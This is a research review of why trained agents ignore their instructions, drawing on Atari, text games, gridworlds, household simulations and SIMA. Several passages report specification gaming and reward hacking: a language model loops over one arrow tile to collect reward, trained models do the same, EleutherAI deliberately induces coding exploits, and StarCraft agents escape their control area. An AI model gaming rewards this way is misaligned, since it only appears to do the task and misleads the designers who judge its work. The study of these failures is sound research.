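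| Game | Brute, original game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, original game | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in the original versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, even though it ignored the screen. With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's scores hardly changed.

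Evaluators had already tried a milder remedy, making the agent wait a random number of steps before it started to play. Machado and colleagues point out that methods like the Brute still do well under this rule because everything after the start remains predictable. As with the changing light in the one-drawer room, a little variety does not help if the agent can still succeed without the input it ignores. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) later used sticky actions in all its experiments, with the same 25% probability.

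### Is an instruction-blind agent gaming its specification?

Unlike the reward in CoastRunners, the reward in CoinRun was correct, but Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end in training, so an agent could earn the reward by learning either to reach the coin or to go right. An agent that ignores its instructions may likewise have a correct reward in every episode and still have no reason to read them, because the mix of tasks makes the instruction predictable.

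The boat earned more reward by circling than it could have earned by racing, so training pushed it away from what its designers wanted. An instruction-blind policy, by contrast, can never earn more than the best policy that receives the instruction. So when the reward for each episode is correct, it does not push an agent towards ignoring the instruction, though it fails to push the agent away from doing so.

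Krakovna and colleagues would still count all three as faults in the specification, because they treat the choice of training environment as part of it. Rewards and environments are hard to separate even in the boat's case, which is one argument for this view. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have circled if the targets had been in slightly different places or if the course had no lagoon.

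Dharna and colleagues also describe StarCraft agents that learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently on their behalf. Dharna and colleagues list the case as a flaw in the environment because the researchers fixed it by changing the rules at the boundary. They add that they would have listed it as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving.

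Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues supports the broad view more strongly. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, so it is hard to say that the agent misunderstood a fully specified task. The task is similarly underspecified for a robot that has only heard "open the drawer" in front of one drawer.

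The argument against calling such failures misspecification is that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, so the label obscures where the fault lies. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples, worth 1 point each, and avoid monsters, which they lost a point for touching. Shields protected the agents but earned no points. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. Yet the training episodes contained enough information to distinguish collecting apples from collecting shields, since only apples earned points. Training on 100-step episodes solved the problem.

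The amount of training variety needed also differs between tasks. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a maze task, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in one corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a shortcut until that region was quite large. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent learned the intended goal after further learning on levels with moved coins, where it received no reward. If the outcome depends this much on how an agent learns, a designer cannot tell from the specification alone whether a task mix is good enough.

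The definitions of goal misgeneralisation do not settle the matter either. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent competently pursue some goal in a new situation and earn little reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task, in the provisional sense that a little extra training would bring the ability out. A robot that knows the word "cup" and opens the drawer anyway meets both definitions. If it had never learned what "cup" means, it might behave identically, but it would meet only the first definition, and Shah and colleagues would call its mistake a failure of capability.

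AI alignment researchers have a parallel dispute about outer misalignment, where the reward is wrong, and inner misalignment, where the reward is right but the agent learns a different goal. For *Pop quiz*, an Alignment Forum post, more than ten full-time alignment researchers classified two scenarios. Most called the first outer misalignment and almost all called the second inner misalignment, even though the second was the first with more information added. The post concludes that sorting failures this way is misguided. *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes sorting them by their main cause, either incorrect rewards in training or how the learner itself tends to generalise. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* recommends first deciding what the reward function and the training process are each responsible for.

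For instruction-following agents, a workable test for specification gaming is how much more reward an agent can earn by following the instruction than by ignoring it. If a policy that never sees the instruction can earn all or nearly all of the available reward, the designers have specified a task that does not require reading, and "specification gaming" is a fair name for the result. If following the instruction would have earned much more and the agent still ignores it, the fault lies in exploration or in how the agent learns, not in the specification. Many researchers would object to this test because it counts CoinRun as specification gaming. They reserve the term for cases where the wrong behaviour is itself rewarded, which was never true in CoinRun.

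### Language models in the old test worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* is a set of small grid-based games from 2017 for studying failures like these. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned its nine games into text and gave them to language models. In the games built around a faulty specification, the agent's *observed reward* differs from a *hidden reward* that measures what the designers wanted.

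Boat Race is a simpler game similar to CoastRunners. The agent earns reward for passing arrow tiles in the intended direction, and the hidden reward depends on progress around the track. The prompts described the grid and the available moves but not the goal or the reward. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. Çağatan and Zhao also told one model outright to complete laps, and separately trained smaller models on the observed reward.

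| Agent in Boat Race | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 or 14 billion parameters, after training | about 22 | about 0 |

In one episode, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells, collecting reward from a single arrow, and continued after noting this in its reasoning. Çağatan and Zhao present this as specification gaming that appears without special training. But GPT-5-mini's observed reward was less than half that of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps. Because GPT-5-mini did worse on both observed reward and lap completion, its strategy looks more like poor play than an exploit.

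The trained models are a much better example. Before training, they scored badly on both observed and hidden reward. Afterwards, they too moved back and forth across one arrow, and their observed reward rose to about 22 while their hidden reward ended near zero. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration: the models found the loop at once and never tried a full lap.

The similarity of the scores may be another reason. The model that completed laps earned an observed reward of about 24, hardly more than the 22 that the trained models earned from the loop. If that comparison holds, a model that tried a lap would have gained almost nothing by switching. The observed reward barely distinguishes the two behaviours, much like the reward in the one-drawer room.

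Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies on the trained models, mostly in a second game, Absent Supervisor. In this game, a short route crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Giving credit to individual steps instead of whole episodes did not change the outcome. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut, and letting the model see ten past steps instead of two did not help. A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the shortcuts, and a bonus ten times as large made the models incoherent. Larger models did somewhat better. With 14 billion parameters, the hidden reward reached roughly 25, compared with an observed reward of about 40, although the researchers ran out of budget before that training run finished.

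The test with an explicit goal comes closest to instruction-following. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward by 31 points, so the instruction had a large effect on that model. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the missing instruction was not the main problem, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking did better without one. But that comparison changes both the model and the instruction, so it cannot separate their effects. The researchers gave the instruction only to a model they had not trained on the game, so it is unknown whether training on the observed reward would have removed the effect.

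An agent can also get a high hidden score by mistake. In a game that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden measure, close to the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile that triggers the shutdown for an object to collect and walked straight into it.

### What collections of cases leave out

Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020. Dharna and colleagues' collection contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new accounts from the researchers involved, and not all of them describe failures. One well-documented case is enough to prove that an agent can behave this way, but even many cases can't show how often agents do, because nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened, and the collectors chose their cases for being surprising.

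Selection also keeps some faults out of the record. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe how experts usually design detailed reward functions by ad hoc trial and error, which probably removes many faults before anyone publishes them. Popov and colleagues mention the flipped brick in part of one sentence of their paper, and it became famous largely because they also put it in a video.

Collections of these cases are especially likely to miss agents that ignore their instructions. A robot that opens the same drawer whatever it is told looks successful when that drawer happens to be the right one, so it attracts less attention than a burning boat going in circles.

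Deliberate attempts to produce specification gaming give a better idea of how common it is, and they do not always succeed. The research group EleutherAI built a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to use these exploits through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. The group suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to generalize cheating from one problem to another. When it trained models on examples instead, GPT-OSS models generalized cheating much more readily.

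## Text games: experiments that remove the instruction or its meaning

A text game describes a scene in words, and the player replies with a written command. In Zork I, for example, the player moves a large rug in a living room and finds a trap door underneath. Someone who has never played can guess that a rug might hide something and that a trap door opens. Researchers adopted these games to test whether an agent understands language, since the player sees and does everything through it.

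Most reward-trained agents have an easier problem than a human player does, because they play the same game, or the same few games, thousands of times and often choose from a list of valid commands instead of composing their own. An agent can then learn which command earns points in which situation without learning what the words mean. To test for this, some researchers have removed the instructions, and others have replaced the words with meaningless codes that still let the agent tell situations apart.

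### Cooking without the recipe

In *Instruction Following in Text-Based Games*, Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that plays cooking games made with TextWorld, a program that generates text games. The opening message tells the player to check the cookbook in the kitchen, cook the recipe and eat the meal. The player earns a point for collecting each required ingredient, for each required step such as chopping or frying, for preparing the meal and for eating it. Opening the cookbook earns no points. A game counts as a success only if the player completes the recipe and eats the meal.

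The agent, GATA (Graph Aided Transformer Agent), was among the best at these games. It keeps a graph of what it has worked out, which can include facts such as "apple needs cut". Tuli and colleagues trained it on either 20 or 100 games and tested it on 20 new ones. At each of the two difficulty levels they examined, it opened the cookbook in at most 3 of the 20 test games. In the rest, it could learn what the recipe required only by trying actions and watching its score.

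The researchers then trained GATA on games without instructions. They deleted the advice to open the cookbook, the recipe inside it and the reminders to pick up a knife before cutting. Points and success rates on the test games stayed largely the same.

To test whether GATA would use the recipe if it came across it, Tuli and colleagues forced the agent to open the cookbook on its first move, which showed it the recipe and added the matching entries to its graph. The agent did no better, so finding the recipe was not the only obstacle.

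If an agent scores the same after its instructions are removed or made meaningless, it didn't need them to get that score. This doesn't show that the agent could never use them, or that a higher score was impossible. A version of GATA that received the same instructions in formal logic completed far more of the harder games.

GATA may have learned so little from the recipe because of how it was trained, although the researchers did not test this explanation. They trained each agent for 100,000 episodes, or about 5,000 attempts at each game in the set of 20. If the opening scene identifies the game, it also determines the recipe, so the scene entropy in training is zero. The agent can then find the right steps by trial and error and remember them. Reading the recipe is even a small disadvantage, because with the discount factor of 0.9 used here, one extra move before the first point lowers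 the value of every later point by 10%. The recipe becomes useful in a new game, but by then the agent has trained for thousands of episodes in which it could succeed without it.

### Points without a finished meal

One of the harder games begins in a kitchen with an oven and a stove. A knife lies on the table, and a raw red potato and a cookbook are on the counter. The recipe says to chop the potato, fry it and prepare the meal, and a perfect game earns 5 points. An agent that never opens the cookbook might play as follows:

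1. It takes the potato, the only food in sight, and earns a point.
2. It takes the knife and cuts the potato. Chopping earns a point, but slicing does not.
3. It cooks the potato. Frying it on the stove earns a point, but roasting it in the oven does not.
4. If both guesses were right, it prepares the meal and eats it for two more points.

The agent finds out at once whether a guess was right. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) reproduces typical messages from such games, which report after a correct cut that the score has gone up by one point.

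Suppose for simplicity that there are two ways to cut and two ways to cook, that recipes call for each equally often, and that a wrong step spoils the dish and ends the scoring. An agent that guesses then gets these results:

| Guesses | Chance | Points out of 5 | Meal completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cut | 50% | 1 | No |
| Right cut, wrong cooking method | 25% | 2 | No |
| Both right | 25% | 5 | Yes |
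| Average | | 2.25 | 25% of games |

The agent collects 45% of the points but completes only 25% of the meals. On the harder level, GATA's success rate was also roughly half its share of the available points. As originally published, before Tuli and colleagues corrected faults in its code, GATA collected almost 40% of the points and completed almost no meals. Earlier work had reported only points, so an agent that earned three of the four points in every game would have looked good without ever finishing a meal.

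Some text games avoid this by rewarding only completion. ALFWorld, a set of household tasks such as putting a clean sponge on a rack, gives a single reward of 1 at the end, as *TALES* (2025) describes. But a reward that rarely arrives is hard to learn from, and researchers still add partial credit. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026), an attempt at an ALFWorld task could earn 0.03 for taking an object, 0.25 for taking and placing one, and 1 for completing the task. The researchers found this necessary to get small language models to do more than explore. Partial credit can be useful in training, but tests should still measure the share of tasks completed.

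### Replacing words with codes

Deleting a recipe takes information away from the agent, whereas *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) removed the text's meaning but kept nearly all the information. After the game shows the text o, the paper's agent, DRRN (Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network), estimates Q(o, a), the expected future reward, for each available command a. Normally, DRRN learns to turn texts into lists of numbers, and similar texts tend to get similar lists.

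In the coded version, a hash function turned each whole text into an integer, which determined a list of random numbers. The same text always produced the same list, but changing a single word produced an unrelated one. For example, a description of the living room might become 0x6fc and "move rug" might become 0x3a04. A person would find the game almost unplayable, but an agent that sees this pair of codes repeatedly can still learn that 0x3a04 is a good choice after 0x6fc, because it only has to remember the value of each pair.

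Yao and colleagues trained agents separately on 12 games written by people. They also tried a version that kept the commands in English but reduced each description to the name of the current location. The table gives average scores at the end of training for five of the games.

| Game | Full text | Location name only | Codes | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 39.4 | 29 | 35.5 | 350 |
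| Zork III | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7 |
| Detective | 290 | 86.3 | 290 | 360 |
| Deephome | 57 | 8.5 | 58 | 300 |
| Pentari | 26.5 | 21.7 | 51.9 | 70 |
| Average share of maximum, all 12 games | 21% | 12% | 25% | |

The agent with codes did better than the agent with full text in five games, equally well in six, and worse only in Zork I. Its average was also four percentage points higher, but this is weaker evidence because about three of those points come from Pentari. The safe conclusion is that these agents scored as well without the meaning of the words as with it. They scored low in most games, so the result applies to the early parts of each game, which an agent can reach by trial and error.

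The agent with codes still relied on the text to tell situations apart. When the researchers cut the descriptions down to location names, scores fell sharply because many different situations then looked the same. The Brute, by contrast, was an Atari program that replayed memorised moves without using the screen, and it failed once the game became unpredictable. Yao and colleagues also varied the random events in each of their games, and the agents with full text and with codes still both averaged about 17% of the maximum score.

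The researchers tested whether what the agents learned in one game carried over to a similar one. They froze the text-processing part of each agent trained on Zork I and trained the rest of the agent on Zork III for 10,000 steps. The agent that used memorised codes scored about 0.3, no better than starting afresh, because the codes contained nothing that could carry over. The ordinary agent scored even lower, so what it had learned about the text of Zork I was of no use in Zork III.

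While playing Zork I, a third agent also practised working out which command led from one description to the next. This forced it to keep information about game events that the score alone did not require. It scored about 1 out of 7 on Zork III, compared with about 0.4 for agents trained on Zork III alone for ten times as long. That is still a poor score, but it suggests that the ordinary agent ignored meaning because its training did not require it to use meaning.

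### Where codes help and where they fail

Yao also co-wrote a partial reply, *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2022). It starts from the problem that the current description often leaves out something important. In Zork I, for example, a player needs a lantern to go underground, but only an earlier message may have mentioned where it is. Researchers call this *partial observability*, and many had tried to solve it with elaborate language processing.

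Gu and colleagues instead gave DRRN a numeric code along with the ordinary text. Their program tracked the agent's location and the latest description of every place it had visited, then converted this record into random-looking numbers. On six games, DRRN's average score rose from 28% to 36% of the maximum. Two agents with more advanced language processing reached 41% and 27% on the same games. A meaningless code can therefore supply much of the information an agent would otherwise have to remember about where things are.

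But when the researchers removed the part that processes ordinary text, leaving only the codes, the average score fell from 36% to 21% and the Zork I score from 51.2 to 4.1. Even a code that perfectly identified the game's hidden internal state reached only 22%.

This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which an agent given only codes averaged 34% on these six games. Gu and colleagues explain that the earlier agent had separate codes for the latest message, the player's belongings and the location. Two situations with the same belongings shared one of the three codes, so experience in one could help in the other. When a single code represents the entire state, different situations have no code in common, so if someone opens a window, the agent has to learn the value of every command again.

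The drop from 36% to 21% shows that an agent needs to treat similar situations similarly. It is weaker evidence that the agent needs to know what English words mean, because replacing a whole text with a code removes both its meaning and its resemblance to other texts. Replacing each word with its own fixed nonsense word would remove only the meaning, but neither study tried this with DRRN.

### Games that cannot be won without reading

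If agents ignore text because they can score without it, one response is to build games they can't win without reading. In *RTFM* (short for "Read to Fight Monsters"), Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019) give the agent a goal, such as "Defeat the Order of the Forest", and a document containing the rules. The document might say that goblins belong to the Order and that fanatical weapons defeat fire monsters. The agent might then be placed on a small grid with a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer. It wins only by picking up the sword and attacking the goblin. The rules change at random in every episode, so remembering earlier rules doesn't help.

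An agent that guesses both the item and the monster should win a quarter of the time, and one that works out the monster but guesses the item should win half the time. In the simplest version of the game, the weaker agents performed almost exactly at these levels. A basic network won 24% of training episodes. An established method for combining text and images won 49%, as did three versions of the researchers' own model, each with one of the links between goal, document and scene removed. Zhong and colleagues observed that these reduced versions often picked up a random item and then attacked the correct monster. The full model won 84% on average, and 83% under rules it had not encountered in training, although its results varied widely between training runs.

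A win earned +1 and a loss −1, so an agent that read further and went from winning half its games to winning all of them would have raised its average reward from 0 to 1. Making the text necessary did not ensure that the agents learned to use all of it. In the hardest small-grid version, even the full model won only 23% of training episodes when trained from scratch. It won 65% after first training on three easier versions, though by then it had also had more training in total.

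An agent may need to read to win a game and still learn little about what the words refer to. *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) examines this with a game called Messenger, in which the agent must collect a message and deliver it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. Any of 12 characters and objects, such as a dog, a thief or a mage, can be the message, the goal or the enemy. Two games may look identical and differ only in these roles, which the agent can learn from a manual written in everyday English. The agent sees each character as an arbitrary symbol, so it also has to discover through play that "dog", "canine" and "mongrel" all refer to the same character.

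The researchers trained agents on 44 games and tested them on 32 new ones. If the dog carried the message in a test game, it had never done so in training. The table shows the percentage of games won in the easiest stage, where the agent only has to walk to the correct one of three stationary characters.

| Agent | Training games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the roles as symbols, with no manual | 89 | 18 |
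| Blends all the manual's sentences together | 90 | 6.7 |
| The full model from RTFM | 98 | 2.5 |
| EMMA, which matches each character to its own description | 88 | 85 |
| Receives the correct match between characters and descriptions | 97 | 97 |

The model from RTFM had the best training score and the worst score on new games. Walking to a character at random would win about a third of the time, so its 2.5% score on new games means it consistently chose the wrong one. It had learned which roles each character usually played and kept to them even when the manual described different ones. Identical scenes required different choices in training, so it must have used the manual, probably to recognise which training game it was in, much as a robot can treat "red drawer" as a label for "pull on the left".

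The agent in the first row received symbols instead of language, and the symbols specified exactly who played which role. It still failed because it memorised combinations, which suggests that poor reading only partly explains the other agents' failures.

Removing part of the manual confirmed that EMMA relied on it. In the second stage, where the characters move, EMMA won 85% of new games with the full manual and 33% when Hanjie and colleagues deleted a sentence at random. A careful reader could often have inferred the missing character's role from the roles of the other two. EMMA had learned to look up each character's description but not to reason from the others. In the hardest stage, where the agent must tell identical characters apart by how they move, EMMA won 10% of new games, while expert human players won 84%.

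Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues (2021), in *SILG*, later trained the same agent design separately on the first stages of both games. It won 89% of new games in RTFM and none in Messenger. RTFM uses the same words in the document and on the grid, so an agent can match names directly. In Messenger, an agent has to learn which words refer to which things on the grid, and it sees far fewer combinations of roles in training. Success in a game that requires reading is therefore evidence only that the agent can do the kind of reading that game requires.

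### Language models in text games

DRRN, GATA and EMMA learned to play from reward, starting with little or no general knowledge. Today's agents usually start as large language models, which already have general knowledge, such as what a goblin is. Replacing the names of things in a game with meaningless ones tests something different in these agents than in the earlier ones, because they can apply written rules about unfamiliar things.

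Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, gave language models written accounts of earlier adventures, from which they had to infer, for example, which weapon defeats which guardian. Some versions used descriptive names such as "dragon-blooded", and others used invented names such as "krev_A". The choice of names had minimal effect on performance. DRRN's score also held up without meaningful words, but DRRN had thousands of attempts to memorise what worked. The language models had not trained on the game and had to infer the rule from the accounts, which still contained it even when the names were invented.

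Misleading names may hurt a model's performance more than meaningless ones. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) describes a test in which models read the formal rules of a game and predicted how play would unfold over several steps. Among the versions with altered names, models did best with random strings and worst with unrelated dictionary words. The researchers suggest that the ordinary meanings of the words interfered with the rules, which would mean that the models were using those meanings and predicted less accurately as a result.

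Neither study trained its models on reward, so neither shows whether reward teaches a language model to ignore its input. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found something close to this in tasks such as planning, mathematics and web navigation. During training, a model's written reasoning could remain varied but come to depend very little on the problem, which they call *template collapse*. To detect it, they tested whether reasoning could be matched to the problem that prompted it. With 64 problems, fully collapsed reasoning would be matched correctly about 1.6% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

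Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to problems on which all of a model's attempts earn similar rewards, so the rewards give little information about which attempts were better. The parts of the training procedure that keep the model's output varied and close to its original style then dominate the changes to the model. Any behaviour that earns similar rewards whatever the request would create this condition. However, they measure written reasoning, and a model might write stock phrases while still choosing actions that suit the problem.

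The most direct recent evidence on instructions comes from ALFWorld. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) tested small language models on 6,554 rewordings of the game's standard instructions, such as "put a book in sidetable". The models had been trained on the standard wording with other researchers' reinforcement learning methods. The most successful agent completed 95.8% of tasks with the standard wording and 61.8% with the new ones. Across all the reward-trained agents, success fell by between a third and a half.

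Replacing "book" with "novel" usually reduced these agents' success to below 20%, while adding a word, as in "hardcover book", did little harm. An agent that ignored its instructions would not have been affected, so these agents, unlike GATA, had learned to depend on their instructions, but they depended heavily on particular words.

The cause was not a lack of vocabulary. When Kim and colleagues showed the larger models a complete list of the game's objects and asked which one a synonym referred to, the models were right nearly 80% of the time, about as often as before reward training. In the game, they often did not take the right object even when it was visible. When the instruction used the object's standard name, the trained agents took the object at over 90% of the steps where it was visible, compared with 20% to 56% when the instruction used a synonym.

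An agent that is asked for a novel and finds a book has some reason to hesitate, because a drawer it hasn't opened might contain an object called "novel". But reward training made the agents much more likely to take an object with a familiar name, and didn't consistently help when the instruction used a synonym. Every training instruction used the game's own name for the object, so matching the two names was always enough.

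## Simulated worlds and robots: experiments that remove the instruction

In a text game, the agent receives only words. An agent in a simulated house, or a robot at a table, also has a camera, and it can often guess from the image what people usually want done there. One way to measure how much the image helps is to remove the instruction and see how much of the score remains. Researchers have done this with navigation agents, household agents, video-game agents and robot arms. Nearly all of these agents learned by imitation. The exception is SIMA 2, a game agent trained partly on reward.

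### Finding the way without directions

In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) objected that researchers usually compared a new agent with one that moved at random, which is easy to beat. They proposed comparing the new agent with the same agent trained without one of its inputs. They replaced either the instruction or the images with zeros and left everything else unchanged, including the training.

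One of the tests was Room-to-Room, in which an agent reads a route through a real home, sees photographs of that home and must stop near the end of the route. In another, the agent must approach a fridge, a bin or a microwave in a simulated kitchen. The table gives success rates in per cent. The scripted agent in Room-to-Room picks a random direction and walks up to five steps, and the one in the kitchen makes 100 random moves.

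| Test | Scripted agent | All inputs | No instruction | No images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-to-Room, familiar houses | 15.9 | 27.1 | 21.2 | 23.0 |
| Room-to-Room, new houses | 16.3 | 19.6 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| Kitchen, familiar rooms | 2.2 | 77.7 | 35.6 | 4.0 |
| Kitchen, new rooms | 1.5 | 18.1 | 7.5 | 3.5 |

In new houses, the agent that could not see did better than the one with all its inputs. In familiar kitchens, the agent without an instruction succeeded in 35.6% of attempts, about the rate it would achieve by picking one of three equally common targets at random and walking to it without error.

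Even an agent with neither images nor instruction beat the scripted one in Room-to-Room, scoring 18.5% in familiar houses. Its only inputs were its last move and the moves available. These were enough because moves in the training routes follow regular patterns, from which the agent could learn simple rules, such as not turning left straight after turning right, or walking forward an average number of steps.

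These figures depend on how the agents were trained. In the runs above, the agent always moved along the demonstrator's route during training, whatever it had predicted. Thomason and colleagues also trained Room-to-Room agents that made their own moves and learned at each step which move would lead back to the shortest path. In familiar houses, the agent with all its inputs then reached 38.6% and the one without an instruction reached 30.6%. In new houses they reached 21.8% and 13.3%, the latter below the scripted agent's 16.3%. With the same routes and descriptions, the instruction therefore added 3 percentage points in new houses under the first training method and 8.5 under the second.

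Thomason and colleagues ran the same comparison on agents that answer questions about a house. On the EQA dataset, an agent that saw only the question answered 48.8% correctly, compared with 64.0% for the full agent and 19.8% for always giving the most common answer. Half the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" were grey. The makers of a second dataset, IQUAD, generated its rooms at random to prevent such regularities, which removed nearly all of the shortcut. There, the question-only agent scored 41.7%, the same as always giving the most common answer, while the full agent scored 88.3%.

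### Household chores

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk then helped to build a harder benchmark, *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), and applied their own test to it. The benchmark has 25,743 written instructions for 8,055 demonstrations, averaging 50 steps each, of household tasks in simulated rooms. A typical task is to put a hot slice of potato on the counter. It has four conditions: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the slice on the counter is the hot one. The benchmark records whether the agent completed the task and what share of the conditions it met.

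The agent trained without language completed 0.2% of the tasks in familiar test rooms, and the best agent with language completed 4.0%. People completed 91% in new rooms. Shridhar and colleagues conclude that the tasks require both vision and language. The tasks surely do, but the scores are weak evidence for it, because when an agent nearly always fails, removing its instruction can't lower its score much. In new rooms, the agent without language met 6.6% of the conditions, almost as many as the 7.0% met by the agent that did best in familiar rooms. An agent can meet a few conditions just by handling the kinds of object it handled in training.

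A test of single steps is more informative. The researchers moved the agent through the demonstration up to a certain point, then let it do only the next step. They scored its success, with a deduction if it took longer than the demonstrator. In familiar rooms, the agent without language scored 87% on heating something and the basic agent with language scored 85%. For cooling, the scores were 89% and 87%, but for finding the way to the next object, they were 28% without language and 49% with it.

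Heating is a generic subroutine. An agent holding food at a microwave does the same thing whether the food is a potato or an egg, and microwaves look much alike across kitchens. The agent needs the instruction to decide where to go and what to fetch. A benchmark that gives equal credit for every step will therefore reward much behaviour that needs no instruction, as the cooking games did when they gave points for picking up the only food in sight.

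### SIMA: designing tests that habits cannot pass

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that plays three-dimensional video games with a keyboard and mouse. It learned by behavioural cloning from recordings of people playing, and it follows short instructions that take up to about ten seconds to carry out, such as "go to your ship". Its designers worried from the start that it might pass their tests without using the instructions. They point out that if a scene contains a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, an agent may infer, without being told, that it should cut the carrot. They therefore wanted scenes that allow many actions and, ideally, several instructions from the same starting point.

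Many tests also changed what counts as success, so that the agent fails as soon as it interacts with a distractor (an object the instruction did not name), even if it might have completed the right task later. Without this rule, an agent told to "lift the green cube" could pass by lifting every object in turn, much as a robot can satisfy any request to open a drawer by opening them all. With the rule, such an agent in a room with three objects passes only if it happens to lift the cube first, which is about one time in three.

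In other tests, the designers give the agent one goal and then interrupt it with another, to check that it responds to the change. Interrupting the agent also helps because, in ordinary tests, the obvious task at the start of an episode may happen to be the requested one, so an agent can pass without following the instruction. After an interruption, only the new instruction indicates the new goal, while the scene and the agent's own movements still suggest the old one, so an agent that runs a habitual routine to its end will fail.

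Many tasks in commercial games have no automatic check, so people who had played the game for at least 16 hours watched and judged videos of the agent. They were told to fail an agent that did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task.

Abi Raad and colleagues measured how much of SIMA's success came from habit by training a version that received no language in training or testing. Its score shows what "simple language-agnostic behavioral priors" can achieve, meaning the things a player tends to do in a given scene regardless of the instruction. This version did far worse than SIMA in all seven environments they tested. It also almost always did worse in a given game than agents that received instructions but had never trained to act in that game.

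The clearest figures come from a separate set of tasks in No Man's Sky, a game about exploring planets. The tasks ranged from "walk forward" to identifying new animals with a special visor. SIMA succeeded in 34% of them, the version without language in 11%, and experienced human players in 60%. So about two thirds of SIMA's successes depended on having an instruction. The human score is low partly because the marking was so strict that some players failed for opening the wrong menu before doing what the instruction asked.

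Strict marking also lowers the score of the version without language, which can succeed only if the first thing it does is the thing requested. The designers intended this, but it means the 11% is specific to these tasks and scoring rules. The comparison also uses only one training run without language, against three for SIMA itself, though this probably matters little with a gap this large.

### What SIMA 2 leaves open

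The successor is more interesting because it was trained partly on reward. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) started with Google's Gemini, a large model that already handled text and images, and trained it on recorded play, then with reinforcement learning. Each practice task consisted of a saved game, an instruction and a program that checked the result, and some tasks carried extra rewards intended to improve instruction-following. For many of the tasks, the researchers placed people in a random game state and asked them for several things one could do from there. This makes the instruction valuable, because the same scene can come with several different tasks.

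SIMA 2 succeeds about twice as often as SIMA and comes close to human players on the games it trained on. But Bolton and colleagues report no version trained or tested without language, so their results include no figure comparable to the 11%. The doubled success rate can't replace that figure, because an agent that aims and uses menus better would score higher even if it paid no more attention to instructions, and its counterpart without language presumably would too. Training an agent on the same rewards without showing it the instructions would have shown how much of the reward can be earned without reading them.

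Many automatic checks look for text that the game displays when a task is complete, and an agent that wanders through menus might trigger one by accident. To prevent this, the new checks require the text to stay on the screen for several seconds. Some also limit how much the agent may do after finishing. More of the tests now give a chain of instructions, and the agent passes only if it completes the whole chain. SIMA scores lower under these rules than under the old ones.

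In one demonstration, SIMA 2 was told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato. It wrote in its internal reasoning that this meant the red house, and went there. In others, it followed instructions in French and Mandarin, although its gameplay recordings were annotated in English. A memorised label could hardly produce such behaviour, so these examples are good evidence that the agent can use what words mean. But because the examples were selected, they don't show how often it does so.

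### Robots trained without instructions

SIMA's testers chose scenes that would expose an agent that ignored its instructions. Standard robot benchmarks mostly lack such scenes, and the same experiment gives very different results on those benchmarks. Lian and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model without instructions on each of three collections of demonstrations, and compared each result with the same model trained with instructions.

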